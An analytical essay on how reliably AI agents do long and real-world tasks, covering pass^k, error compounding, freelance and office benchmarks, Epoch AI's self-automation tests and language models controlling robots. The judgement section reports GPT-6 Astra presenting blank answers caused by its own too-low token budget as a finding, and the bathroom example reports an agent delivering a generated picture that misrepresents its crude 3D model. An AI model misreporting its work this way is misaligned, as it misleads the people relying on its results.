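A mathematician with a proof checker needs only one of an agent's attempts to succeed, but an airline with eight refunds to pay needs the agent to get all eight right. If the agent sends one refund to the wrong account, a correct second attempt pays the right customer but doesn't recover the first payment.

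Much work falls between these cases because people can check it in stages. In the 100-step task with 99% success per step, an agent that can check its work only at the end, and must start over after a failure, needs about 273 steps on average. If it can check after every ten steps and redo only the last ten, it needs about 111. Frequent checks therefore avoid most of the repeated work, provided that the agent can undo what it did. It can't undo an email to a customer, for example. Code is unusually easy to check and undo, since tests can run after every change and the old version is still there.

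Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. Programs score all the tasks, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few are "punishing". An agent can therefore often make a mistake, notice it and carry on without penalty. Software developers work this way most of the time, but people sending emails and banks making payments usually can't.

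#### Repeating the same task

GPT-5's results show that an average success rate can be a poor guide to pass^k. Suppose GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the third of tasks with mixed results. Its average over all three groups would then be 50%. If every task had a 50% chance of success, all six attempts would succeed on only 1.6% of tasks, and at least one would succeed on 98%. With GPT-5's mixture of tasks, those shares would be about 34% and 66%.

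This is fairly good news for an employer if someone can tell in advance which tasks the agent can handle. Neither METR's horizon nor pass^k measures whether the agent itself can tell. Rabanser and colleagues call this property predictability in their Princeton study of reliability.

The five attempts per task in that study are also too few to distinguish a fairly reliable agent from a very reliable one. An agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task will succeed five times out of five 59% of the time, and one with a rate of 99% will do so 95% of the time. If each did the task five times a day on the job, the first would make a mistake about every two days and the second about every 20 days. Pooling many tasks gives a better estimate of the average success rate, but an airline also wants to know the rate for the requests it receives most often.

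### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The p^n model assumes that a step doesn't get harder because it comes late in a task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. A model received a dictionary that gave every word a number. In each turn it got one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Nearly every model they compared got the first turn right. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was less than 50% likely to still have the right total after 15 turns.

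The models' accuracy on each turn also got worse as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. Models, including larger ones, made more errors when they saw more errors in their own earlier answers. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It is plausibly a side effect of pre-training, in which a model learns to continue text in the style it has seen so far, since text with many mistakes usually goes on to contain more.

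Reasoning before each answer largely removed the effect. It also let models do far more steps in a single reply, with GPT-5 completing more than 1,000 and Claude Sonnet 4 completing 432. Adding numbers is very different from running a service desk, and all these models are old now, but the experiment is good evidence that the training which made models better at mathematics also helped them carry out long sequences of simple steps. Barnett's argument for a long gap leaves out this kind of transfer.

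#### What a small gain per step is worth

Sinha and colleagues also use the p^n model to argue against pessimism. An agent has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%. A benchmark of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, which looks like stagnation, even though the agent could do tasks ten times as long.

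Agents can get the same benefit by fixing their mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but notices and fixes 90% of those mistakes, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting mistake, and its horizon is again ten times as long. METR's original paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes. The prediction that agents will never manage long tasks is therefore weak if it assumes a fixed failure rate.

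Mineault and colleagues are less optimistic. They think models now make fewer errors per step, partly because they use reliable tools, but are no better at recovering from errors over the course of a task. They calculate that the 50% horizon grew 240-fold from GPT-4 to Mythos, while the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon stayed at about 0.2. Their distinction between making fewer errors and recovering from them may be too sharp, because an agent that always repairs the same share of its errors would also have a constant ratio.

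Their example of poor recovery is a chess program. They asked GPT-5.1 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to build a web application for practising three positions in which White can win in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for the board and the pieces, but the positions they supplied were usually illegal or otherwise invalid. In one case Claude Code, an agent that runs Anthropic's models, had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions, but after repeated failures it kept making up new ones by hand. A novice programmer might struggle with the board but would notice that the exercises didn't work.

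Newer models may well pass this test, as Mineault and colleagues expected. The weakness still matters, because an agent can fix only the mistakes it notices. Sun and colleagues found that reasoning models often accept flawed solutions to problems they can solve themselves. An agent doesn't need to notice an error unaided if a test or a library can report it. Self-correction is therefore likely to work best on the same checkable tasks that suit reinforcement learning.

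Recovery also has to happen in time. An agent that discovers a wrong payment a minute after making it has recovered in one sense, because it can apologise and ask for the money back, but the employer still has a problem. The agent has to catch errors like this before it acts.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have followed very similar trends. If horizons double every four months, a 99% horizon of 14 minutes will reach eight hours in about 20 months, and one of 4 minutes will take about 27. Counting from early 2026, agents could become 99% reliable on day-long software tasks between late 2027 and mid-2028. The gap between superhuman mathematics and reliable action would then be short, at least for self-contained tasks that a program can score.

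### Horizons on an AI company's own work

Real tasks are less tidy than METR's test tasks, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It also found that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has some of the best figures on this. It uses data from OpenAI researchers' own use of agents to estimate how often the agents completed tasks without help, with tasks grouped by how long a person would have needed. The last two rows of the table, which are not OpenAI's, come from drawing a curve like METR's through each month's two success rates, with the tasks in each group placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale.

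| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Agents could finish much longer tasks half the time, but the tasks they could finish fairly reliably were about as long as before.

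The 80% figures are fragile. They describe tasks much shorter than any in the two groups, and if October's 35% had been 32%, the implied horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16. But Ramez Naam, a technology writer who analysed OpenAI's data in more detail, reached a similar conclusion. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

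Naam calculates that METR's benchmark would imply an 80% horizon 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI. Part of this difference arises because METR times people who are new to a task. An expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, so an hour of METR's tasks could take an OpenAI researcher as little as six minutes. That would still leave a factor of about three unexplained. The benchmark figure is also an extrapolation from Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, because METR had not measured the newest models on its old suite.

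Success also varied widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. We would expect this spread if the flat curve comes from a mixture of tasks that suit agents and tasks that don't. An employer could hand over monitoring long before the other two, though a person would still have to find the failures, which would be about one task in five.

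OpenAI has a strong incentive to make agents work well on these tasks, and its researchers know better than most people how to use them, so other employers are unlikely to get better results from the same models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. If METR is right that all the horizons rise together, OpenAI's 80% figure should start to catch up within a few months. If the curve keeps getting flatter, agents will complete longer and longer projects, but people will still have to check much of their shorter work.

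## Can agents do people's paid computer work?

METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for agents. That is roughly true of software, but not of the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a set of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents succeed on long projects about as often as on short ones, or slightly more often. Current models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly, but they can make digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. An agent's time horizon on METR's tasks is therefore a poor guide to what paid work it can do, and researchers have to test agents on that work directly.

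### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built the index with the data company Scale AI. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), all the projects came from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, and had been done by people with at least 2,000 hours of experience there. Each freelancer supplied the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. The clients had paid an average of about $600 per project, and the freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each. For one project, which took 60 hours, the client sent photographs of a set of earbuds and wanted a 3D model and five animations of the product's features. Another client wanted an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for specific instruments.

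Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would consider it at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. An agent gets no credit for a nearly finished animation. The index includes only projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening, so design, video and audio make up a large share of it, and its automation rate isn't an estimate for remote work as a whole.

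When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By mid-2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the figure first reported for Fable 5, 16.1%, which covered only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish. The first figure is 35 successes out of 218 and the later one is 38 out of 240, so the evaluators probably tested the other 22 projects later. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the best rate today is presumably higher.

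Some of the increase came from better test conditions. In the first round, agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications. They also had a critic, a second agent that opened the finished files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for revision. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both worked under the newer conditions, so the difference between them is better evidence of progress in the models. That comparison isn't quite equal, because Fable 5 costs more per token and had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8.

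At that price, Fable 5 would not clearly be cheaper than a freelancer. If it used its full budget every time, each acceptable project would cost $150/0.158, or about $950, compared with the $600 that clients originally paid. The real cost is lower, since most projects finished within the budget, but a client would also have to check about six projects to find one that was good enough.

The failures can be hard to spot. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the finished room that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring looked far better than earlier attempts, but a professional would not have accepted its crudely rounded prongs.

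#### An AI judge for the same work

Human evaluation is expensive, so the researchers built an AI judge that could open both sets of files and inspect them as a client would. They calibrated it on four older agents, which human evaluators had passed on 3.3% of projects overall, then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

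The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking progress. It would be a poor source of training rewards, because even if it accepted all of GPT-5.5's good projects, about 65% of the projects it accepted from that model were not good enough.

This result supports Barnett's premise that most valuable work is hard to check. It also qualifies the good results of Rosset and colleagues' checker for computer-use agents, which mostly had to establish what an agent had done. Judging a 3D model also requires skill with the software and a sense of what a client will accept. The Center for AI Safety points out that operating such software is among agents' weakest skills, so an AI judge tends to have the same weaknesses as the agents it grades.

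### Office work

Most office work produces text, slides and spreadsheets. OpenAI's GDPval and Mercor's APEX-Agents test agents on this kind of work. Brand and Burnham compared both with RLI in February 2026.

| | RLI | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Real freelance projects | Experts in 44 occupations | Bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers |
| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
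| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Files provided | Only those needed | Only those needed | Many irrelevant ones as well |
| Grading | People compare the work with a professional's | Experts compare the work with a professional's | An AI model checks a list of required facts |
| Best score in February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

These scores are old, but the contrast between the first two tests is still interesting because both measure how often the agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. GPT-5.2 met that standard on 71% of GDPval tasks but 2.5% of RLI projects.

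In a typical GDPval task, the agent prepares a price quotation for a customer who wants to buy medical equipment, using the customer's request and a spreadsheet of prices. The agent has to look up the relevant standards on the web, but it is given the right price list, and the customer doesn't change the order halfway through. RLI projects are also clearly specified, so that can't explain the gap between the two benchmarks. The more likely reasons are that RLI projects take longer and that models handle text much better than video or 3D design. Poor test conditions in RLI's early rounds may also have contributed.

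APEX-Agents includes some of the mess of real work. In one task, an agent has to decide whether a data breach exposed what European law counts as personal information, using a file system that also contains another client's documents and privacy laws from elsewhere. The designers used AI models to make the tasks harder, so it isn't clear how well the tasks represent ordinary professional work.

The tasks in AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, are far messier. All 91 come from projects lasting several weeks, and the facts needed for them are scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met more of the grading criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

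#### Partial credit

The 3% is so low partly because a model fails a task if it misses even one criterion. On 60 of the 91 tasks, at least one model met more than half of the criteria. Partial credit would show this as substantial progress, which is hardly visible when only finished tasks count.

Both ways of scoring are useful, but only full completion measures how many tasks are ready to use. An agent that gets nine of ten prices right in every quotation scores 90% with partial credit and 0% for full completion, and the company can't send any of its quotations without correcting them. An agent that produces six perfect quotations out of ten and leaves the other four blank scores 60% either way, and the company can send those six.

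The difference matters for computer-use scores, which are now high. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well agents operate ordinary software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on it at about 40 minutes per task, up from 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a score like that includes partial credit, an agent could earn it by finishing nearly three-quarters of its tasks, or by doing nearly three-quarters of every task and finishing none. Anthropic claims 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on a later version, OSWorld 2.1, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Because the versions differ, that score isn't directly comparable with Astra's.

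News reports on Agents' Last Exam have covered both agents' failures and their progress. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built the exam from working professionals' assignments to test predictions that agents would surpass people at almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that agents completed only about one task in four in early results. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points, though on a measure that gives partial credit. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) adds that Astra's average covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which Fable had used a fallback model. The lower cost may matter more than the lead over Fable, since Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor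 at less than a third of the price.

A legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, is much stricter. The work must meet every requirement, and a serious factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces the score to zero. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passes more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. The ratio alone doesn't show how often either model passes, since it would be the same for 4% against 2% as for 80% against 40%.

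### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work. These tests are less artificial than benchmarks because the employer already knows what it wants from the task and whether it would use the result.

#### Three tasks in February

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how Anson Ho, a researcher there, began with three of his own tasks. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get an agent to do it. To pass, the work had to be good enough for him to use.

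For the first task, Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 adjustable parameters. The site it built worked, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original model's. For the second, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from survey data that Ho supplied. Ho gave it about 40 comments over two rounds of feedback, then decided it would be easier to rewrite the article from scratch. The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and Epoch AI's website, a tedious job that takes Ho about two hours. No agent got further than the Substack step.

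Ho thought AI had an even chance of being able to rebuild the website by late 2027, publish the article by mid-2028 and write it by about the end of 2028. He found writing the article easier than building the website, so his forecast is a small example of Moravec's paradox. He argued that companies can make more money from coding than from writing and that it is hard to measure whether an article has improved, reasons that have little to do with evolution.

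#### Eleven tasks in October

In the next, larger test, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and experiment design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

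*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how Epoch AI graded AI agents' work against requirements it would also apply to an employee's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI was happy to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

The 65% figure may overstate how much of the job AI can do, because the requirements on a rubric aren't equally hard and the models may have met mostly the easy ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. If the missing third of a research plan takes most of an expert's time, a draft that meets 65% of the requirements might save only a small part of the work.

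A person also has to find out which third is missing. The rubric scores come from graders who had already read the work carefully, and an employee would have to do the same reading before fixing the draft. This can take more effort than it saves. In Ho's article, he wrote 40 comments and still preferred to start again. An agent's work can therefore improve a lot without saving much time, then suddenly become very useful once it is good enough to accept.

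Making a basic chart is one task that has already reached that point. Epoch AI had planned to include it but dropped it because Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate this step. That success rate is good enough here because a person can see at a glance whether a chart is right and can easily ask for another.

Removing the chart task also makes progress harder to see. If it had stayed as a twelfth task with full marks, a simple average of 65% would have become about 68%. Dropping each task once AI can do it is a reasonable way to look for remaining weaknesses, but a test built this way will always show AI failing at what is left, and it hides how much of the job AI can already do.

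None of the six models in Hong's November test met the standard for employees either, although they included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest overall scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

### Why the work fails

A single score combines failures with different causes. An agent may misread the screen, lack information that an employee would have, make a poor decision with good information, or stop too early. Each would need a different fix, and developers are much further along on some fixes than on others.

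#### Perception

Many of the failures in February came from trouble seeing or operating the screen. When Ho asked Claude to download an article from Google Docs, it clicked on the File menu and reported that nothing had opened, although he could see the menu. It then copied the text one block at a time, and on a second try it began reading the article from screenshots. ChatGPT's Atlas browser copied the main text but made up the footnotes. These mistakes fit METR's finding, which Ho cites, that time horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures. That would reduce a five-hour horizon to between three and eight minutes.

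Agents have become much better at this in 2026, as the OSWorld scores suggest. The computer game Slay the Spire provides further evidence. The player builds a deck of cards and fights a long series of battles, and an agent has to click on the right things throughout. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98%, but at the hardest setting it won only 17%, compared with about 85% for the best human players. The controls are the same at both settings, so most of the gap with the best humans must come from the quality of Astra's decisions.

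The faked bathroom picture and the AI judge suggest that agents still struggle with 3D design software. But errors of perception should be the easiest of these failures to fix with practice, since a program can often check the result.

#### Missing context

Employees know things that aren't in their instructions, such as which client dislikes long reports or which spreadsheet everyone has stopped using. AA-Briefcase tests whether an agent can find such facts when they are written down somewhere. The weaker models often overlook the relevant files. The stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details they could find only by combining several sources. These failures are harder to notice and probably do more harm, because the finished work looks complete.

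Some context isn't written down. Ho thought Claude's article fell short partly because Claude had too little information about how he likes to write. This is Dwarkesh Patel's argument about learning on the job, and better access to files can solve only part of the problem.

Epoch AI's October test suggests that a lack of context doesn't fully explain why models fail at this work. The models had roughly the context a new employee would have, and their work still wasn't acceptable. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's style before it designed a graphic, but its chart was cluttered with far too much information. An Epoch AI designer given the same task made a simple one. The model evidently had enough information to identify the simple house style, but didn't follow it.

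This doesn't refute Patel, because the test allowed one attempt with no feedback and could therefore measure only an employee's first day.

#### Judgement

The clearest example of poor judgement comes from one of the research tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment that tested other AI models. It set a token budget, which limits how much text a model can write. A reasoning model uses much of this budget on its working, and if it reaches the limit before finishing, it returns no answer.

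Astra set the budget too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Suppose a model would answer 70% of the questions correctly without the limit. If the limit stopped 22% of its runs at random, its score would fall to about 55% (0.78 × 70%). In practice, the limit would probably stop more runs on hard questions, which need more working. The model would then seem weak on hard problems, a finding believable enough that it could easily be published.

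A careful researcher would have been suspicious of so many blank answers, looked at a few, raised the limit and rerun the experiment. A system that can solve nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 can work out that a model can't answer if it is cut off, but Astra apparently didn't check whether the experiment measured what it was supposed to.

The software ran, and Astra collected the results and wrote them up, so the mistake didn't come from trouble with acting either. The example fits poorly with the idea that models can already reason and only need to learn to use a computer. Astra's reasoning failed too, at a point where no answer key or test would have revealed the error. Sun and colleagues found a similar weakness when models graded flawed solutions.

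#### Persistence

Some agents stop while they still have time and money to do better. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave two agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer questions from two unpublished papers. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for running models unspent, although they could see what remained and had been told to use it. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach. When their own reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats instead of redoing the work.

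Agents can keep going on some long tasks. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 other agents for eight days to write a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop. An agent writing an operating system gets plenty of feedback, because a program either runs or crashes. But a research paper can be finished and still be mediocre, and an agent that is too easily satisfied with its work has no reason to keep improving it.

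The Remote Labor Index tests used an independent critic to address this problem. The researchers found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, and that the critic improved the results and made better use of additional money. If a second agent can get the first to carry on, then agents sometimes stop early because they don't notice that their work isn't good enough. But a critic can only ask for improvements it recognises as necessary, and the AI judge's generous marks suggest it will miss many.

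### How much higher scores would mean

Results on all of these tests will probably soon be out of date. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in about eight months, partly because of the better test conditions. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%. Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released about two months later, scored 51.4% and 53.9% in Anthropic's comparison. Scores on GDPval were already close to the ceiling in February, and OpenAI has since made a second version with longer projects, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor.

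Ethan Mollick's experience with Fable 5.2 also suggests that benchmarks with strict scoring can make models look less useful than they are. In One Useful Thing, he calls it "almost" AGI, which he defines as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He thinks its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or made-up facts. He excludes most actual jobs from his definition because using a computer is only one part of them, so his view is compatible with Epoch AI's finding that no model met its standard. An expert who can steer the model and discard its bad ideas gets much more out of it than an employer who wants it to complete a task unsupervised.

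Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as scores on RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents rise, but they warn that even very high scores would not show that AI could take over whole professions. In all three tests, the agent receives a single set of instructions, works alone and hands in the result. Somebody has already decided what needs doing, collected the files and written the brief. In most jobs, these tasks are a large part of the work, and the instructions change as the client sees drafts and realises what they want.

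They expect the professions to change as programming has, with people doing less of the work themselves and spending more time planning, delegating and checking. Ho gives the example of Epoch AI's podcast, for which the staff write questions in advance. AI may well become better than they are at writing those questions. The hard part would then be listening to the guest and asking a good follow-up question, which the staff had hardly thought of as a separate task. Ho therefore expects his job to last several years after AI can do the three tasks in his test.

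High scores on a single attempt would also leave open whether agents are reliable. One of the few figures for repeated attempts comes from AA-AnalystAgent, in which models answer questions using real spreadsheets and reports. A typical question is how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. That is a strong result for this field, but Astra still got more than a third of the questions wrong at least once.

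## What can AI systems do in the physical world?

Barnett's argument suggests that AI should be furthest behind in physical work, where practice is slow and mistakes are hard to undo. If a robot knocks a bowl off a table, somebody has to clear up before it can try again, whereas an agent that produces a bad spreadsheet can produce another one. Specialised robot systems were indeed still doing badly in July 2026, but by November general language models that had never practised the tasks were beating most of them.

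### Why robots get so little practice

Most robot-control systems learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the system to reproduce the person's movements. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of two-armed robots for which four operators recorded 100 demonstrations of each of 18 real tasks, such as plugging in a charger and hanging up mugs. The 1,800 recordings total about 18 hours, an average of 36 seconds each.

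At that pace, one robot would have to move nonstop for about six years to make as many attempts as R1-Zero made in training. Resetting the scene adds to that time. Before each test run on RoboDojo's real robots, a person puts every object back in place, guided by a picture of the correct layout overlaid on the live camera image. Three people later score the recording.

A failed attempt also reveals little about what went wrong. A mug on the floor doesn't show whether the robot misjudged the mug's position, gripped it badly or moved too fast. Parts wear out too, and two robots of the same model can differ in cabling and camera alignment, so a movement that works on one may miss on the other.

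A simulator avoids most of these problems because it can run many copies of a scene and reset them instantly. But it only approximates friction, contact, motor errors and camera noise, so a robot can learn a movement that works in the simulator and fails on a real table.

Even within a simulator, skills learned by imitation can be fragile. On the RoboDojo benchmark, the best specialised system scored 22.0 out of 100 on one group of tasks in a standard scene. Its score fell to 1.6 when the background, lighting, objects and clutter changed, and homes vary at least that much.

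### From camera images to movement

Many specialised systems are vision-language-action models. They take camera images and an instruction in words, often with the current positions of the robot's joints, and output the next few motor commands. RoboDojo's simulated robot has two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, and it receives new target positions 25 times a second. World-action models are similar, but they also learn to predict how the scene will change.

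A general model such as Claude Fable 5.2 can't control motors this way. Libnanews' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) notes, from Amazon's data sheet, that it accepts text and images but produces only text. It therefore has to direct a robot through code or other tools. Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, a study from Apple, describe a harness for doing so:

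1. The model requests camera images and, where available, measurements of distance.
2. It writes a program that specifies where the gripper should be at certain times, which way it should point and whether it should be open.
3. Software calculates the joint angles for those positions, fills in a smooth path between them, and rejects any movement that is too fast or out of reach.
4. The robot moves, and the model looks at the result and writes the next program.

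The basic version of this harness has no ready-made command for grasping or placing an object, so the model has to choose where to grip a mug and how to approach it. The model can't change a movement once it has started, even if the mug slips.

### Household tasks and clocks

Margondai and colleagues cite Stanford University's 2026 AI Index for the finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. They don't identify the robots or say whether the tests took place in homes, and "real household tasks" could also describe ordinary chores in a simulator. The 12% figure is therefore weak evidence about how a robot would do in someone's kitchen. They also assume a human baseline of 100% because people do such tasks routinely.

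RoboDojo's results on physical robots are similar, and the test conditions are much clearer. In July 2026, the best of ten specialised systems completed 12.8% of its attempts. Experts steering the same robots by hand completed 100%. The arms and grippers were evidently good enough for the tasks, so the main problem was the software controlling them.

Some weaknesses appear even in tasks that require no movement. R&D World reports another AI Index result, in which the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. By then, a version of Gemini had reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad. This looks like Moravec's paradox, but it doesn't fit Barnett's explanation, because clock reading is very easy to check. A program could draw millions of clocks and mark the answers instantly. It seems more likely that developers had given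 clocks little attention, in which case the weakness could disappear quickly.

Newer models can get a lot of spatial information from images. On RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks for a one-armed robot, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 75.8% of attempts using only ordinary camera images, with no distance measurements or information about the cameras' positions. It worked out distances by comparing views from different cameras. When Bagherieh and colleagues replaced the images with written descriptions, its success rate fell to 36.8%. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 completed only 10.7% of attempts with the images alone, so not all current models have good spatial perception.

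### The Fable claim and RoboDojo

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and said it was much better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, even on tasks it had never explicitly been trained to do. In the announcement, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic said the model beat other leading models on the simulated RoboDojo tasks with the same harness, and that it also beat "most AI systems built specifically to control robots". A video shows the model controlling robots as they solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture.

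The quoted passage doesn't include a score, and a model may not need a high one to beat most of the specialised systems on RoboDojo. In July, a score of 10% would have beaten all 30 specialised systems. RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks test precision, memory, long sequences of steps, unfamiliar instructions and changes of scene. Bagherieh and colleagues provide independent evidence from Opus 5.5, which is less capable overall than Fable 5.2.

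| System | RoboDojo success rate in simulation |
|---|---|
| Best specialised system, July 2026 | 8.8% |
| Opus 5.5, no practice | 26.4% |
| Opus 5.5, after one attempt at each task | 57.6% |
| Best leaderboard entry, November 6 | 68.9% |
| Human experts, by remote control | 76.0% |
| Opus 5.5, after practising each task | 84.1% |

Even without practice, Opus 5.5 was well ahead of every specialised system on the July leaderboard, so Anthropic's claim is believable. But a success rate of around 26% would be far too low for useful work.

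Practice helped greatly, although it didn't change the model's parameters. The agent kept a folder of notes and code, and after each round it was told only whether each attempt had succeeded. In a mahjong task, it had to stand a tile at the end of a row but wasn't told that the tile also had to be the right way up. It compared the final images from a failed and a successful attempt, found that the symbol was upside down in the failed one, and recorded which end was the top. Its success rate on new layouts rose from 10% to 100%.

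The 84.1% doesn't show that Opus 5.5 controls the robot better than a person does, because the simulator paused while the model thought, and the model received a written scoring guide for each task. The researchers also ran the practice five times for each task and kept the most successful run.

The improvement still bears on two arguments for a long delay. The agent practised each task at most 48 times per run, compared with the millions of attempts in R1-Zero's training. Some of what it learned also carried over to new tasks. After it had attempted ten tasks, its success rate on 12 that it hadn't yet tried rose from 24% to 47%. Dwarkesh Patel had found that written instructions were a poor substitute for learning on the job, but they worked well here, perhaps because much of what the agent needed to remember could be written as code.

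### On real robots

Apple's researchers also tried Opus 5.5 on three physical robots of the same type, which differed in wear and camera alignment. The twelve tasks included nesting cups and pushing cubes into a straight line with a spatula. Without practice, the model succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts. FLUX 3 Action and π0.5, two leading specialised systems, succeeded in 49 and 30 attempts.

That comparison somewhat favours Opus, because only Opus could restart the robot after a collision had stopped it. Without that ability, Opus succeeded in 94 attempts, still nearly twice as many as FLUX. Opus also made sensible use of its surroundings. When an upside-down bowl was too wide to grip, it slid a plate against the bin the bowl was on, then pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate.

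The main drawback of Opus is that it is slow. Opus and FLUX both put a cube and a banana in a bowl in all nine attempts, but Opus took an average of 182 seconds, including 138 seconds of thinking, while FLUX took 30. Across all tasks, Opus's successful attempts averaged 280 seconds. At that rate, 48 practice attempts would take less than four hours, not counting resets. That is a reasonable amount of practice for a task a robot will do every day, but a robot that needs three minutes to clear two objects is much less useful in a kitchen.

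The trials were also too few to establish how reliable Opus is. On ten of the twelve tasks, it succeeded in all nine trials, but a system with a true success rate of 72% on a task would do the same on that task about one time in 20. In two of Opus's four failures, a bowl rolled off the table.

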